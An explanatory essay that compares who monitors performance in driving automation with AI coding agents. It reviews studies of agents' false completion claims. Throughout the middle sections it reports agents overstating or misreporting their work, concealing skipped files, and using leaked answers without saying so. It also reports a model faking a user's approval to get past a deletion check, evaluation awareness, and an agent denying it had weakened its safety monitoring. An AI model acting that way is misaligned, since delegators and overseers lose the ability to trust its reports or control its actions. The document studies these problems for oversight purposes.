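# Should an AI agent's task include checking its own work and reporting honestly on it?

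## Who watches the system's performance in driving automation and in software agents

An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task over many steps by using tools such as a code editor, a terminal or a browser. The delegator is the person or system that gives the agent its task and relies on the result. The agent usually sends a closing message, and a busy delegator may have little else to judge the work by. The delegator therefore needs to know whether the task included testing the result and reporting truthfully on it, or whether the checking was left to the delegator.

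For example, an engineer at an online shop tells an agent to fix a bug that charges some customers twice. When the payment provider answers slowly, the shop's software stops waiting and sends the charge again, and both charges go through. The agent finds the retry in the code and gives both attempts the same order number, so the provider can recognise the second as a repeat. It then sends the engineer a one-word message, "done".

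The engineer has learned very little from this message, because it would be the same in three very different cases. The agent may have reproduced the double charge, made its change and confirmed that the second charge was gone. It may have edited one file and run nothing. Or it may have run the shop's tests, found two of them failing, and attributed the failures to an older problem.

Engineers who automate driving have had to divide work between person and machine in a similar way, and have documented the division in some detail.

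### What counts as the driving task

The usual vocabulary comes from the standard J3016, *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021). SAE International, an association of vehicle and aerospace engineers, prepared it with ISO, the international standards organisation. J3016 sorts driving automation into levels, from 0 (none) to 5 (full), according to who does what. It describes roles and imposes no requirements. The manufacturer assigns a level to a feature as a statement of design intent, and no set of tests can settle the level conclusively. Someone who neglects a role still holds it, so a driver who stops watching the road while a Level 1 cruise control is on still has the role of driver.

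The central term is the dynamic driving task, which means all the real-time functions that someone or something must perform to operate a vehicle in traffic. Strategic choices, such as where to go and when, fall outside it. SAE International lists six subtasks:

1. steering;
2. accelerating and braking;
3. monitoring the driving environment, which means detecting, recognising and classifying objects and events and preparing a response;
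4. carrying out that response;
5. planning manoeuvres;
6. making the vehicle conspicuous with lights, horn, signals and gestures.

A convenient shorthand holds that the driving task includes watching how well the system drives. That is not on the list. The third subtask is a kind of monitoring, but its object is the road. (Loose paraphrase is perhaps to be expected here. Kim (2026) points out that the taxonomy addresses experts, while its actual audience takes in the media and the wider public.)

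SAE International defines "monitor" in four senses. Monitoring the user means assessing whether the human is performing the expected role, mostly to guard against misuse and over-reliance. Monitoring the driving environment is the third subtask mentioned earlier. Monitoring vehicle performance means looking for faults in the car, such as a bad brake. Monitoring driving automation system performance means evaluating whether the automation is doing its share of the driving appropriately. Two notes to that definition assign this last job to the driver at Levels 1 and 2 and to the automated system itself at Levels 3 to 5.

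The shorthand needs a modest correction. The list of subtasks is open-ended ("without limitation"), and SAE International later extends event detection to the automation's own undiagnosed errors, so the task does include some self-monitoring. But the plain statement of who watches the automation is in the levels. That is reasonable, because a person driving an ordinary car has no automation to watch. The duty arises only when somebody hands over part of the driving, and somebody must then decide who holds it, as with the engineer and the payment bug.

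### Who detects a failure and who responds

The allocation in the 2021 edition runs as follows.

| Level | Who monitors the automation | Who notices a fault in the car | Who responds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | The driver | The driver | The driver |
| 3 | The system | The fallback-ready user, if the fault is evident | The fallback-ready user |
| 4 and 5 | The system | The system | The system |

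At Level 1 the automation handles either steering or speed, and at Level 2 it handles both. The driver does everything else and supervises the automation. SAE International uses "supervise" to mean both monitoring the feature and responding when it goes wrong. If adaptive cruise control fails to keep its distance from the car ahead in a curve, the driver has to notice and brake. The driver cannot rely on an alert, because these features cannot recognise some events.

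At Level 3, the system performs the whole driving task and monitors its own performance within its operational design domain (the conditions its designers built it for, such as slow traffic on a freeway). The person in the driver's seat becomes a fallback-ready user, who need not supervise but must be able to drive and be receptive to alerts. In most cases, this person still has to take over when the system cannot continue. SAE International distinguishes receptivity from monitoring by noting that a person can become aware of a ringing telephone without having been monitoring it.

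Suppose one of the radar sensors fails, so the system can no longer reliably detect objects in its path. The system detects the failure and alerts the user with a request to intervene. It then slows down and keeps driving for several seconds to give the user time to take over. The user either continues driving manually or brings the car to what SAE International calls a minimal risk condition, a stable stop that lowers the chance of a crash. The system also issues this request when the car is about to leave its operational design domain.

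Even at Level 3, the human must detect some failures, because the system is responsible for its own driving but not for every part of the car. When a tyre bursts, the user feels the car pull and takes over, with or without an alert. SAE International does not expect the user to notice when the glass falls out of a side mirror, since the loss is not apparent and does not affect the system's driving. The September 2026 edition of SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* includes the user's duty in its short description of Level 3: "human driving needed following an alert or evident vehicle malfunction".

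From Level 4 up, the human has no role in either column. If a brake caliper malfunctions at Level 2 and the car pulls to the left under braking, the driver notices the drift and corrects it or switches the feature off. At Level 4, where the people on board are passengers, the system detects the drift, corrects it, and continues in a restricted mode until it reaches a minimal risk condition. Level 5 differs from Level 4 only in that it isn't restricted to a limited domain.

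A Level 4 vehicle can still request help from a person. In one of SAE International's examples, a vehicle stops for an object that seems too large to drive over, and a remote assistant looks through the cameras, sees an empty bag and tells the system to proceed. The system does the driving throughout. Self-monitoring also has a limit at any level, because a system that has lost all power or computing capacity cannot detect or report anything. For that case, a vehicle may have a function outside the automated driving system that brings it to a controlled stop in its path.

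### How regulators treat the handover

J3016 is not binding, but type-approval rules are. The clearest example is *UN Regulation No. 157*, from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), which governs automated lane keeping systems. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties, according to the United Nations. The regulation's term for a request to intervene is "transition demand". While the system drives, the driver may use the car's displays for activities other than driving, such as watching a film. The displays must shut off those activities automatically as soon as the system issues a transition demand. UNECE gives this rule as an example of its measures against misunderstanding and misuse.

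Great Britain's legal test for a self-driving vehicle draws the same distinction between monitoring the system and responding to it. The Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* explains that a vehicle drives itself when no individual is controlling it or needs to monitor it. Vehicles approved under Regulation 157 should meet this test if they can operate in the United Kingdom. The person in the driver's seat does not have to monitor the system but must still respond to a transition demand.

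Newer rules add to the car's self-monitoring by requiring the manufacturer to produce evidence that the car performs as intended. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) reported that a UN vehicle standards forum approved the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems in June 2026. Regulation No. 185, the binding version for countries that use UN type approval, is not yet in force. The United Nations (2026) circulated the draft on 30 July, and it counts as adopted unless more than one-fifth of the parties object within six months, by the end of January 2027. A companion text, the global technical regulation summarised in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), requires manufacturers to document a safety case showing that the system can safely perform the entire dynamic driving task, and to validate it in simulation, on test tracks and on real roads.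 It also includes a framework for monitoring and reporting after the vehicles are in use.

How the system should hand control back to the user is still under discussion. The October 2026 documents listed by GlobalAutoRegs include proposals from Canada, Finland, the Netherlands, Norway and the European Transport Safety Council. Under these proposals, the system would escalate its warnings if the user was not re-engaging. It would reduce its control gradually as the user took over, and could take control back if the car was becoming unsafe. If the user was still not suitably engaged when time ran out, the system would have to abandon the handover, bring the car to a minimal risk condition, and tell the user why. To count as suitably engaged, the user would have to be sitting where they can operate the controls, be looking at areas that matter for driving, and have shown an appropriate response.

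These proposals may change, but the reasoning behind them applies well beyond cars. A handover is not complete until someone has taken in the alert. An agent that records a serious problem only on line 400 of a log has barely issued an alert.

### Three duties in the payment example

The comparison with driving fits software agents less well partly because J3016 concerns monitoring in real time, while a coding task ends in a product that somebody accepts or rejects. For a software agent, "watching its own performance" covers three separate duties: monitoring progress during the work, verifying the outcome, and reporting.

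Watching progress is closest to what a Level 3 system does. The agent compares the output of each command with what it expected. Suppose that, halfway through the payment job, it runs the shop's tests, and every test that contacts the payment provider fails because the agent's machine has no password for the provider's test server. An agent that is watching its progress works out that the missing password caused the failures, not its own change. It can then ask the engineer for the password, much as the Level 4 vehicle asked about the bag, or hand the job back. It can also continue with a simulated provider and remember that it did so. An agent that is not watching its progress might delete the failing tests and treat that as a fix.

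The harness, the software around a model that gives it tools, memory, instructions and stopping rules, can perform part of this duty from outside the agent. It can end a run that has frozen, as the separate stopping function does in a car whose computer has failed. It is much less likely to detect that the agent is fixing the wrong thing.

Verifying the outcome means checking whether the finished change does what the engineer wanted. The agent could set a simulated payment provider to respond slowly, place an order with the old code, and confirm that the customer is charged twice. It would then repeat the order with the new code and confirm that the customer is charged once. It should also check that a customer who intentionally buys the same item twice still pays twice, because a fix that blocked every repeat payment would pass the first test and lose the shop money. Watching progress can't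 replace these checks, because every command could succeed and customers could still be charged twice if the shop's mobile app has its own copy of the retry code that nobody mentioned.

Reporting means telling the delegator what happened. For the payment job, a useful message might read: "Both attempts now use the same order number. With a simulated slow provider, the shop now makes one charge instead of two. I haven't run the change against the provider's test server because I don't have a password. Customers who already paid twice haven't been refunded." The engineer can read that in perhaps fifteen seconds and get a fair idea of what to do next.

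Honest reporting and verification can each occur without the other. An agent that writes "I changed the retry and ran nothing" is reporting honestly on unverified work, and the report is helpful because the engineer now knows to test. Another agent may test carefully, find that the double charge still occurs on the mobile app, and write "done" anyway. More testing would not fix that, because the agent already knows about the double charge and hasn't told the engineer.

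The engineer's instruction to fix the bug doesn't assign any of these duties. An engineer who follows each step and reads every changed line is supervising, as a driver does at Level 2. One who turns to other work until a message arrives is in the position of a fallback-ready user, which is safe only if the agent detects and reports its own failures. One who lets the change go straight into the live shop is in the position of a passenger. The instruction is the same in all three cases, and the agent could end any of them by reporting "done". A carmaker settles who has which duties before anyone switches the feature on, and the driver can be expected to find this in the owner's manual, but nobody has settled it for the payment bug.

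## How often agents say a task is done when it is not

A false completion claim is a report that a task or step is done when it is not, such as the engineer's agent sending "done" while the shop is still charging customers twice. The term covers honest mistakes as well as deception. Several teams measured false claims about agents' work in 2026, and their figures run from 0.18% to 80.4%. That range greatly overstates their disagreement, because they counted different things as false and divided by different totals. A delegator needs to know both before using any of these figures.

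### What the false part can be

In the simplest case, the agent reports an action it never took. It tells the engineer that both payment attempts now carry the same order number, but anyone who opens the file can see that it hasn't changed.

A test that the agent never ran is harder to catch, because skipping it doesn't change the product. The agent's claim that all tests pass may even be true by luck. The engineer has to search the record of the agent's commands to find out whether it ran the tests, and run them herself to find out whether they pass.

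An agent can also call partial work complete. For example, it might fix the payment retry on the website, never look at the mobile app, and report that customers will no longer pay twice. The report is convincing because every edit it describes is real.

Invented data and results can do damage outside the code. Suppose the engineer also asks how many customers paid twice last month, and the agent answers 212 without having queried the orders. Someone may then issue 212 refunds. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 describes a smaller case. (A system card is the document in which a developer publishes a model's test results. Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 are one model with two levels of safeguards.) Someone had asked Fable 5.1 to count how many alerts in a row had received no human response. The model claimed that a user, whose name it had made up, had congratulated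 it, and it reset the counter.

Partial work called complete seems to be the most common of these in practice. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents*, studied SWE-chat, a collection of real conversations between developers and coding agents. They looked for cases in which a developer challenged a claim and the agent then admitted that it was wrong or unsupported. They sorted 339 such claims into four categories:

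- misreported observations;
- misattributed evidence;
- overstated task success;
- faulty technical explanations.

Overstated task success accounted for 69.3% of the claims. This category covers statements that the work is complete or behaves correctly when the agent's records do not establish this. In some cases the agent had also made real edits and passed checks.

Two of the other categories are easy to overlook. In one, an agent offers a real test result as proof that today's code works, but the test was run on yesterday's version. In the other, an agent can fix the double charge but attribute it to the wrong cause. The engineer may not mind today, but whoever works on the payment code next will start from a false explanation.

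None of this covers reports that contain no false statements but leave out the part that matters. Researchers disagree on whether to count these omissions, and for some models the choice completely changes the result.

### Honest mistakes and contradicted claims

In one conversation that Yang and colleagues describe, a user's database was missing some tables. The agent added code to create them and told the user that the tables would now exist when the program needed them. The user restarted the server and got the same errors. When the user objected, the agent looked again and found that its new code threw away every database command, because each block of commands began with a comment. The agent had edited the code, but it had reported a result that it had apparently never observed.

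That differs from an agent that runs the shop's tests, sees two fail and reports that all passed, because the second agent already had the failures in its own log.

Yang and colleagues distinguish claims that applicable evidence contradicts from claims that go beyond what the records establish in scope or certainty. They note that a claim without support may still be true, and they don't treat a report as unfaithful just because a test is missing. For example, an agent can report "I changed the retry" without a test, but it would need a lot of testing to support "Customers will never be charged twice again."

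*Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) uses a narrower definition. It says an agent overclaims when, in its final response, it claims an action or a level of completion that evidence in its own context contradicts. The definition doesn't depend on what the agent intended or whether the work turned out well. An agent that opens 31 of 40 files, finds every defect and says it reviewed all 40 has still overclaimed.

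The record of the agent's tool calls is the best evidence for sorting these cases. It can establish whether the agent took the action and whether the bad result had reached the agent before it wrote its report. If the result had, the agent was not uninformed, but it may have misread the output or lost track of it in a long session. It may also have trusted someone else's claim. Smyth and colleagues quote Anthropic's admission that its model Opus 5 can pass on claims from subagents (further agents that it starts to do part of the work) without verifying them. In that case, the main agent accurately repeats what the subagent told it, and the false claim originated with the subagent.

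Determining whether an agent knew its report was wrong requires looking inside the model. Anthropic used a tool that turns a model's internal activations into written descriptions, mostly on an early version of Mythos 5.1. In some transcripts, the model appeared to treat a caveat as important and then left it out of its answer. This is about as close as anyone gets to evidence of a knowing omission. But the descriptions are themselves a model's output, and Anthropic ran the tool on transcripts that its monitoring had already flagged as concerning. The finding therefore suggests that knowing omission happens, but it doesn't show how often.

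An agent that tells an annoyed user "you're right, I never ran that" may only be agreeing with the user, so its admission is weaker evidence than it seems. Yang and colleagues treated the user's challenge and the agent's admission together as a sign that something was wrong with the agent's claim, then compared the claim with the records to find out what. They left 56 of their 395 claims unresolved because the records did not show what state the work had been in.

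### Two rates that are easy to confuse

Suppose an agent works on 100 tasks. An independent check, meaning a test or review by someone or something other than the agent, finds that 70 succeeded and 30 failed. The agent claimed success on 69 of the 70 successes and 24 of the 30 failures.

| | Agent claimed success | Agent did not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task succeeded | 69 | 1 | 70 |
| Task failed | 24 | 6 | 30 |
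| Total | 93 | 7 | 100 |

The agent claimed success 93 times, and 24 of those claims were false, a false-claim rate of 26%. On the same tasks, it failed 30 times and presented 24 of those failures as successes, a concealment rate of 80%. "Concealment" here does not imply intent.

An engineer whose agent has just reported a task done needs the false-claim rate, which is the chance that the report is wrong. Someone deciding whether to leave the agent unattended needs the concealment rate, which measures how often a failure comes without a warning. The agent did not claim success on seven tasks, and six of them had failed. It was therefore right about 86% of the time when it withheld a claim of success and about 74% of the time when it made one.

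The false-claim rate depends heavily on how hard the tasks are. If *s* is the share of tasks that succeed, *f* the share that fail, *c* the share of successes the agent claims and *h* the concealment rate, then

false-claim rate = *fh* / (*fh* + *sc*).

Suppose the agent is given easier work, so that 95 tasks succeed and 5 fail. If it claims all the successes and conceals four of the failures, its false-claim rate falls to 4 in 99, or 4%. If it is given harder work, with 40 successes and 60 failures, and conceals 48 of the failures, the rate rises to 48 in 88, or 55%. The concealment rate is 80% throughout. An agent's false-claim rate can therefore fall sharply because the agent has become more capable, even if it behaves the same way when it fails. The delegator benefits by receiving fewer wrong reports, but also has a reason to stop checking, and the remaining failures are just as well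 hidden as before.

Published studies often divide the false claims by all the tasks instead, which here gives 24%. This figure can never exceed either of the other two, and when most tasks succeed, it can be tiny even for an agent that reports nearly every failed task as done.

### Reports in real coding sessions

The most recent measurement is also the closest to everyday work. To estimate how common the problem is, Yang and colleagues set the confessions aside and randomly sampled 500 SWE-chat sessions, taking one report from each session that had one. They removed reports that were out of scope or that they could not classify, which left 435. One author checked each report against the preceding conversation and tool records, and another verified the result. They found at least one unfaithful claim in 162 of the 435 reports (37.24%).

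The 37% figure is the share of all reports, good and bad, that contained at least one misleading claim. That claim could be a faulty explanation in a job the agent had otherwise done properly, so the figure doesn't mean that 37% of the tasks were unfinished. Because it is a share of all reports, it is also neither a false-claim rate nor a concealment rate. It supports the conclusion that a developer who reads an agent's report as a plain record of events will be misled about something in more than a third of cases.

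In the confessed cases, dealing with the problem after a challenge took on average 4.3 further messages from the user and 12.71 minutes of recorded agent time, not counting the time the user spent reading and typing. Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.28% of their messages in these cases, compared with 17.90% in a random sample from other sessions. These figures cover only false claims that somebody caught, and the effects of the rest are unknown.

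The random sample matters because an earlier study lacked one. Tang and colleagues, whose annotations were the starting point for the confessed cases, analysed 20,574 coding-agent sessions. According to Smyth and colleagues, inaccurate self-reporting made up 22.58% of the misalignment episodes in that study. Yang and colleagues explain that the study identified reporting problems when a developer corrected the agent or pushed back. The 22.58% is therefore closer to a share of complaints than to a share of reports, and it leaves out false claims that developers never noticed. Yang and colleagues also mention that the share has grown over time, which may mean that agents misreport more often or that they have got better at the other things developers complain about.

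### Reviews of files the agent never opened

Smyth and colleagues measured concealment directly with a test called OverclaimBench. They had agents review a folder of files, then compared each agent's final report with the record of what it had read. Three of the five scenarios involve code: a security audit of a billing service, a review of an infrastructure configuration, and a decision on whether a payments service is ready to ship. The other two involve documents: turning a software team's backlog into a planning brief, and vetting a set of mathematical proofs before sign-off.

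Some earlier studies gave agents impossible tasks. In one by Guo and colleagues, as described by Smyth and colleagues, the researchers broke tools, removed files or planted decoy sources, and found that agents concealed the obstacle and reported success. The OverclaimBench tasks are all feasible. The files fit within each model's context window (the amount of text it can take in at once), the tools work, and the prompt does not encourage cheating. The prompt also asks the agent to report how it scoped its review, so an agent that doesn't mention unread files has left out something the user asked for.

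Smyth and colleagues used a generous measure of reading. They counted a file as touched if a single line that appears nowhere else in the folder reached the agent, whether the agent opened the file, searched it or had a subagent read it. Even so, the agent left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of 1,140 runs. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each report with the list of untouched files and judged whether the agent admitted the gap, said nothing about it, or explicitly claimed a complete review. Smyth and colleagues call the last two misleading, and 80.4% of the incomplete runs had misleading reports.

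The eight proprietary models did as follows. Each had 100 runs except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code scenarios and had 40.

| Model | Incomplete runs | Silent about the gap | Claimed a complete review | Misleading share of incomplete runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 61 | 0 | 36 | 59% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 53 | 1 | 39 | 75% |
| Grok-4.6 | 82 | 54 | 8 | 76% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 75 | 14 | 48 | 83% |
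| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 40 | 12 | 22 | 85% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 82 | 46 | 28 | 90% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 59 | 22 | 34 | 95% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 78 | 31 | 44 | 96% |

The four open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, fell between 65% and 85%.

Grok-4.6's honesty ranking depends heavily on whether silence counts against it. It made an explicit false claim in only 8 of its 82 incomplete runs, by far the lowest share in the test, but it said nothing in 54 of them. Counting only false statements would rank it as the most honest model tested. A user waiting for a warning would have done better with Opus 5, which was never silent and admitted in 25 runs that the work was incomplete.

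Agents that did more of the work did not always report on it better. Fable 5 completed more reviews than Opus 5 (47 versus 39), but it misled the user in a larger share of the reviews it left incomplete. GPT-5.6-sol had the best coverage of the three GPT models, but it hid nearly all of its gaps.

The 80.4% is a concealment rate. The published counts also let us calculate a minimum false-claim rate for this kind of task, meaning the share of claims of a complete review that were false. The agent falsely claimed a complete review in 409 runs and touched every file in another 366. Even if it claimed a complete review in all 366 of those, 409 of its 775 claims were false, or about 53%.

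To test whether unread files mattered, Smyth and colleagues planted between one and four defects in each scenario. Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed these defects at about 1.8 times the rate of agents that touched every file. They missed more because they skipped files, not because of what they claimed afterwards. But the false claim removes the user's reason to look in the skipped files.

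In a further 1,200 runs with six of the models, Smyth and colleagues either required agents to share the work with subagents or prohibited them from doing so. Requiring subagents raised coverage, but a large majority of the reviews that remained incomplete were still misleading.

A long file review is tedious and easy to cut short, so these percentages can't be assumed to apply to bug fixes like the one in the payment code. Newer models have also been released since the test, including Anthropic's Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2. Every model in the test, from every maker, misled the user in more than half of its incomplete reviews, and that result is probably more durable than the exact percentages.

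### What Anthropic reports about its own models

Anthropic's figures look surprisingly low next to these. During reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model attempts tasks and earns rewards for good results, an automated classifier flagged episodes in which the model's final report contradicted what it had done. It flagged 0.18% of episodes for Mythos 5.1. Claude models seem to have improved, since the rate on the same training tasks was 0.59% for Opus 4.6 and 0.46% for Sonnet 4.6, the two oldest models in the comparison, and between 0.16% and 0.30% for more recent ones.

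Anthropic gives a rate of 0.20% for Fable 5 over its full set of training tasks. In OverclaimBench, the same model explicitly claimed a complete review that it had not done in 39 of 100 runs, almost two hundred times as often. The comparison is rough, although both rates are shares of all runs or episodes. Part of the gap must come from the tasks, and part probably comes from Anthropic's classifier, which was built to flag only clear-cut cases. Such a classifier produces few false positives but misses many real cases, so its rates are better read as minimums than as estimates. They are most useful for comparing one Claude model with the next.

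Anthropic also tests for false completion claims in its automated behavioural audit. One model acts as an investigator and puts the model under study through about 4,100 simulated situations, from routine office work to attempts at misuse. Another model scores the transcripts on several dozen kinds of behaviour, including claiming that a task is complete, successful or verified when it is not. Mythos 5.1 did better on this behaviour than earlier Claude models, with a lower score. The score is an average on a ten-point scale across all the situations, including many with no task to finish, so nobody can convert it into a false-claim rate or a concealment rate. Anthropic recommends using the scores mainly to compare models.

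The audit scores important omissions separately, along with failure to disclose bad or lazy behaviour. Mythos 5.1 scored about the same as other recent models on these measures. That is a little discouraging, because about a third of the misleading reports in OverclaimBench misled by leaving something out.

Anthropic tested whether its models would disclose in their final messages where they had found an answer. It gave them coding tasks whose solution was already somewhere in the project, for example in a newer release of the same package, where a model could find it without breaking any rule. Mythos 5.1 used a leaked answer without disclosing it 70.1% of the time. Opus 5 did so more often and Mythos 5 less often, though the difference between Mythos 5 and Mythos 5.1 was not statistically significant. In such a case, the statement "the fix is in and the tests pass" is true, but an engineer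 who reads it will think the agent worked out the fix itself and may trust it with a harder job as a result.

More recent models have done better overall. In *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026), Anthropic reports the best scores to date on its behavioural audit and says it has widened its alignment testing to cover longer tasks and impossible ones. Those additions are welcome because Anthropic had earlier listed long sessions and impossible tasks among the audit's blind spots. The overall score also covers misuse, fraud and much else, so it does not measure false completion claims separately.

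Tests are also harder to interpret when a model can recognise them as tests. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) cites the system card for Mythos 5.2. In 43% of that model's audit transcripts, an investigator with access to its internals found signs that it was treating the situation as a test and that this had shaped a concrete choice. The figure was 36% for Opus 5.5 and 35% for Mythos 5.1. According to cheema, Anthropic gives little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect on the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test probably reports more carefully than it would at work, in which case the audit would make its reporting look better than it is, but this is a guess. The same doubt applies to OverclaimBench, though if its agents were reporting more carefully than usual, its results are even more worrying.

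Smyth and colleagues note that OpenAI's own system card for GPT-5.6 lists "overclaiming success" among the misaligned behaviours seen in coding traffic.

### What single incidents cannot show

Most people hear about individual incidents, some of which are alarming. Anthropic describes one in which Fable 5.1 was trying to free computing capacity through a deletion that required the user's explicit approval. The model passed the approval check by making up a quotation from the user. ABC News reported in October 2026 that an OpenAI agent had falsely denied weakening its own safety monitoring.

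Such cases prove that a failure can happen, and they often show how. They can't show how often it happens, because nobody knows how many uneventful jobs there were for each one. Dramatic cases are also more likely to be reported. People write up a deleted database but usually not a false "done" on a minor bug, even if the second happens a thousand times as often. Some collections contain only failures by design. For example, Anthropic picked the examples discussed in thezvi's *Claude Opus 4.8* to show where that model falls short of a human researcher. Many of them, thezvi remarks, involve fabrication or skipping easy checks. This helps describe the model's failures, but no one can tell from it how much of the model's work goes wrong.

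The same caution applies to the confessed cases in SWE-chat. Overstated success makes up 69.3% of them, but they include only claims that a developer noticed and the agent then admitted. Developers tend to notice a failed fix when they restart the server, while a test that never ran may go unnoticed for months, so the true proportions could be quite different.

Even a count given with its total can mislead. Anthropic puts the group of cases that includes the invented quotation at less than 0.01% of monitored completions. A completion is presumably a single output from the model, and a long job can require hundreds of them, so the share of jobs affected could be far higher. The count also includes only cases that the monitoring flagged. Monitoring is more likely to catch an invented approval for a deletion than a false "done" sent to an engineer whose customers are still paying twice, because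 the "done" looks like any other message.

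## Whether the delegated task should include checking and reporting

An engineer who hears only "done" about the payment fix might object that the agent hasn't finished, because nobody knows yet whether customers still pay twice. She might object that anyone who does a job for someone else owes them reasonable care and an honest report, whatever the instruction was. Or she might decide that the agent's opinion of its own work was never worth having, and that she should have arranged for someone else to test it.

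An established practice supports each of the three reactions, and they lead to different rules about who checks the work, when they check it, and what the agent is obliged to do if nobody mentioned checking.

### Checking as part of the job

If the agent doesn't test its fix, the engineer has to find out what it changed and run the slow-provider test herself. The agent could have done this with less effort, since it had just read the code and had the project open. If she skips the test too, the fix will first be tested when customers use it.

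Many software teams already count testing as part of finishing the work. In Scrum, a small team builds a product in fixed periods of a month or less. *The Scrum Guide* (Schwaber and Sutherland, 2020) requires a Definition of Done, a formal description of the quality measures that the product must meet. Work that falls short can't be released to users or presented at the review where the team shows its results, and it goes back on the list of things to do. The team is responsible for its own verification, so it can't pass untested code to a later stage.

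Scrum makes the whole team responsible for checking the work, so one developer can test what another wrote. For an AI agent, the nearest equivalent of the team is the main agent together with its subagents and harness. The engineer can hold that whole system responsible for checking, regardless of which part ran the tests.

Scrum's all-or-nothing definition of "Done" works poorly for agents. Suppose the criteria include a test against the provider's test server, and the agent has no password for it. On a strict reading of Scrum, the agent can't present its fix, and the engineer loses work that is probably right. A delegator who accepts only finished work also gives the agent a reason to say the work is finished when it isn't. The rule needs to let the agent hand over partial work labelled as partial, and that label is useful only if the agent reports honestly on unfinished jobs as well as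 finished ones.

### Care and candour as standing duties

Lawyers have dealt with delegated work for much longer than programmers have. In agency law, a principal engages an agent to act on the principal's behalf and under the principal's control, as when a seller consigns a painting to an auction house or a company appoints an officer. The usual reference in the United States is the American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law, Third, Agency* (2006), a systematic statement of the common-law rules. DeMott, in *Fiduciary Principles in Agency Law*, explains that fiduciary duties come with the relationship itself, so a contract that sets up an agency cannot disclaim them.

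Three sections bear on checking and reporting:

- Section 8.08 requires the care, competence and diligence that agents normally exercise in similar circumstances. An agent who claims special skill has to meet the standard that goes with the claim.
- Section 8.11 requires reasonable effort to give the principal facts that the agent knows and that are material to the agent's duties.
- Section 8.12 requires the agent to keep and render accounts of the principal's money and other property.

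Under the first of these, nobody would need to tell the agent to run tests. Professional programmers normally run them before handing over a change to payment code, so a product sold as able to do a programmer's work would be expected to do the same.

The duty to inform covers the agent's own conduct. In one of DeMott's cases, the principal hired an agent to find a horse for his son, a championship rider. The agent didn't disclose the horse's history or that he was also acting for its owner. The horse proved untrainable. When the principal sued, the agent argued that the law treats a principal as knowing whatever the agent knows, so the principal couldn't claim to have been misled. The court rejected this argument because that rule exists to protect outsiders who deal with the principal through the agent. If a coding agent doesn't mention two failed tests and a developer defends its silence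 by pointing out that the failures were in the log, the developer is making much the same argument, and it should be rejected for the same reason.

The parties can change these duties by agreement, some more easily than others. DeMott notes that they can raise or lower the standard of care, and that a principal can decline to receive certain kinds of information. Disloyalty is harder to excuse, because the principal's consent generally counts only if the principal knows the material facts. A similar rule makes sense for software. The engineer may say "don't bother testing this", but she can't sensibly waive truthfulness about whether a test took place, because she would then have no way to know what she had accepted.

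Some human agents do not have to report on their work unless asked. Nebraska's statute on powers of attorney, as reproduced by Counsel Stack, does not require an agent to disclose receipts, payments or transactions unless a court orders it or the principal or certain others ask. The agent then has thirty days to comply or explain the delay. That rule may suit a daughter who pays her father's bills, but it would be useless for a payment fix that goes live this afternoon. The default therefore has to fit the kind of work.

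A more serious difficulty is that AI agents are probably not agents in the legal sense. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) describes an apparent consensus that the common law cannot treat them as agents, and uses agency law only to analyse the problem. *AI Agents and the Law* (2025) points out that software, unlike a human agent, does not consent to the principal's control. Enforcement is also missing. A disloyal human agent may have to compensate the principal, hand over any gains and give up commission, but a coding agent has no commission to lose. Agency law is therefore a good guide to what a delegator should be able to expect, but something else has to make the agent meet those expectations.

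### A checker who did not do the work

Engineers of critical systems are reluctant to rely on producers to check their own work, because someone who has misunderstood a requirement tends to write a test with the same misunderstanding. For example, a customer who wants two kettles might place two identical orders within a minute. If the payment agent assumes that such orders must be a mistake, it may block the second one, write a test confirming that the shop blocks it, and truthfully report that the test passes.

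The engineering standard IEEE 1012 covers verification and validation, which roughly means checking that a system meets its specification and that it does what its users need. It describes checkers as independent when they took no part in development, answer to a different organisation, and have a budget the developers don't control. Checkers who took no part in development can catch faults the developers missed. Separate management and funding help when a checker understands a fault but would prefer not to report it.

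Auditing also reflects a distrust of people checking their own work. Under separation of duties, the clerk who enters an invoice can't also approve its payment, so an error or fraud has to get past two people. Likewise, outside auditors shouldn't audit accounts they prepared.

Some developers of AI agents have started to build in a similar separation. OpenAI sells always-on agents called dots, each with its own computer and access to apps that the user connects. OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) describes a separate check before a dot acts. Such a check may not be independent if a copy of the same model does it, since the two copies are likely to share misunderstandings. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026), a framework for software that AI models build, defend and test, treats independence as something to measure. For its highest level of autonomy, it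 calls for an independent check, preferably a deterministic one, meaning a program that always gives the same verdict on the same input. For the payment fix, a short script that counts the charges on each order would be enough, provided the agent hadn't written it.

Even when someone else checks the work, the producer still has to report on it. A company draws up its accounts before the auditor examines them, and an auditor who was told only "done" could not begin. Developers on a project with independent verification still test their own code, if only because it is slow and embarrassing to have someone else find the obvious faults. Schwaber and Sutherland write that inspection without transparency is "misleading and wasteful". An independent tester who doesn't know that the agent used a simulated provider may repeat the simulation and never test the real provider.

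### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

The two companies have written rules that come closest to the standing duties of agency law. OpenAI's Model Spec publicly describes how its models should behave. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* announced the current version, which is organised around five values, on 29 October 2026. One value is honesty and transparency, which means being truthful about what the model knows, what it does and what it is uncertain about, according to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026). Another is care, which includes doing work that people can rely on. Under a new section on human oversight, the model should make errors and risks visible, according to KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026).

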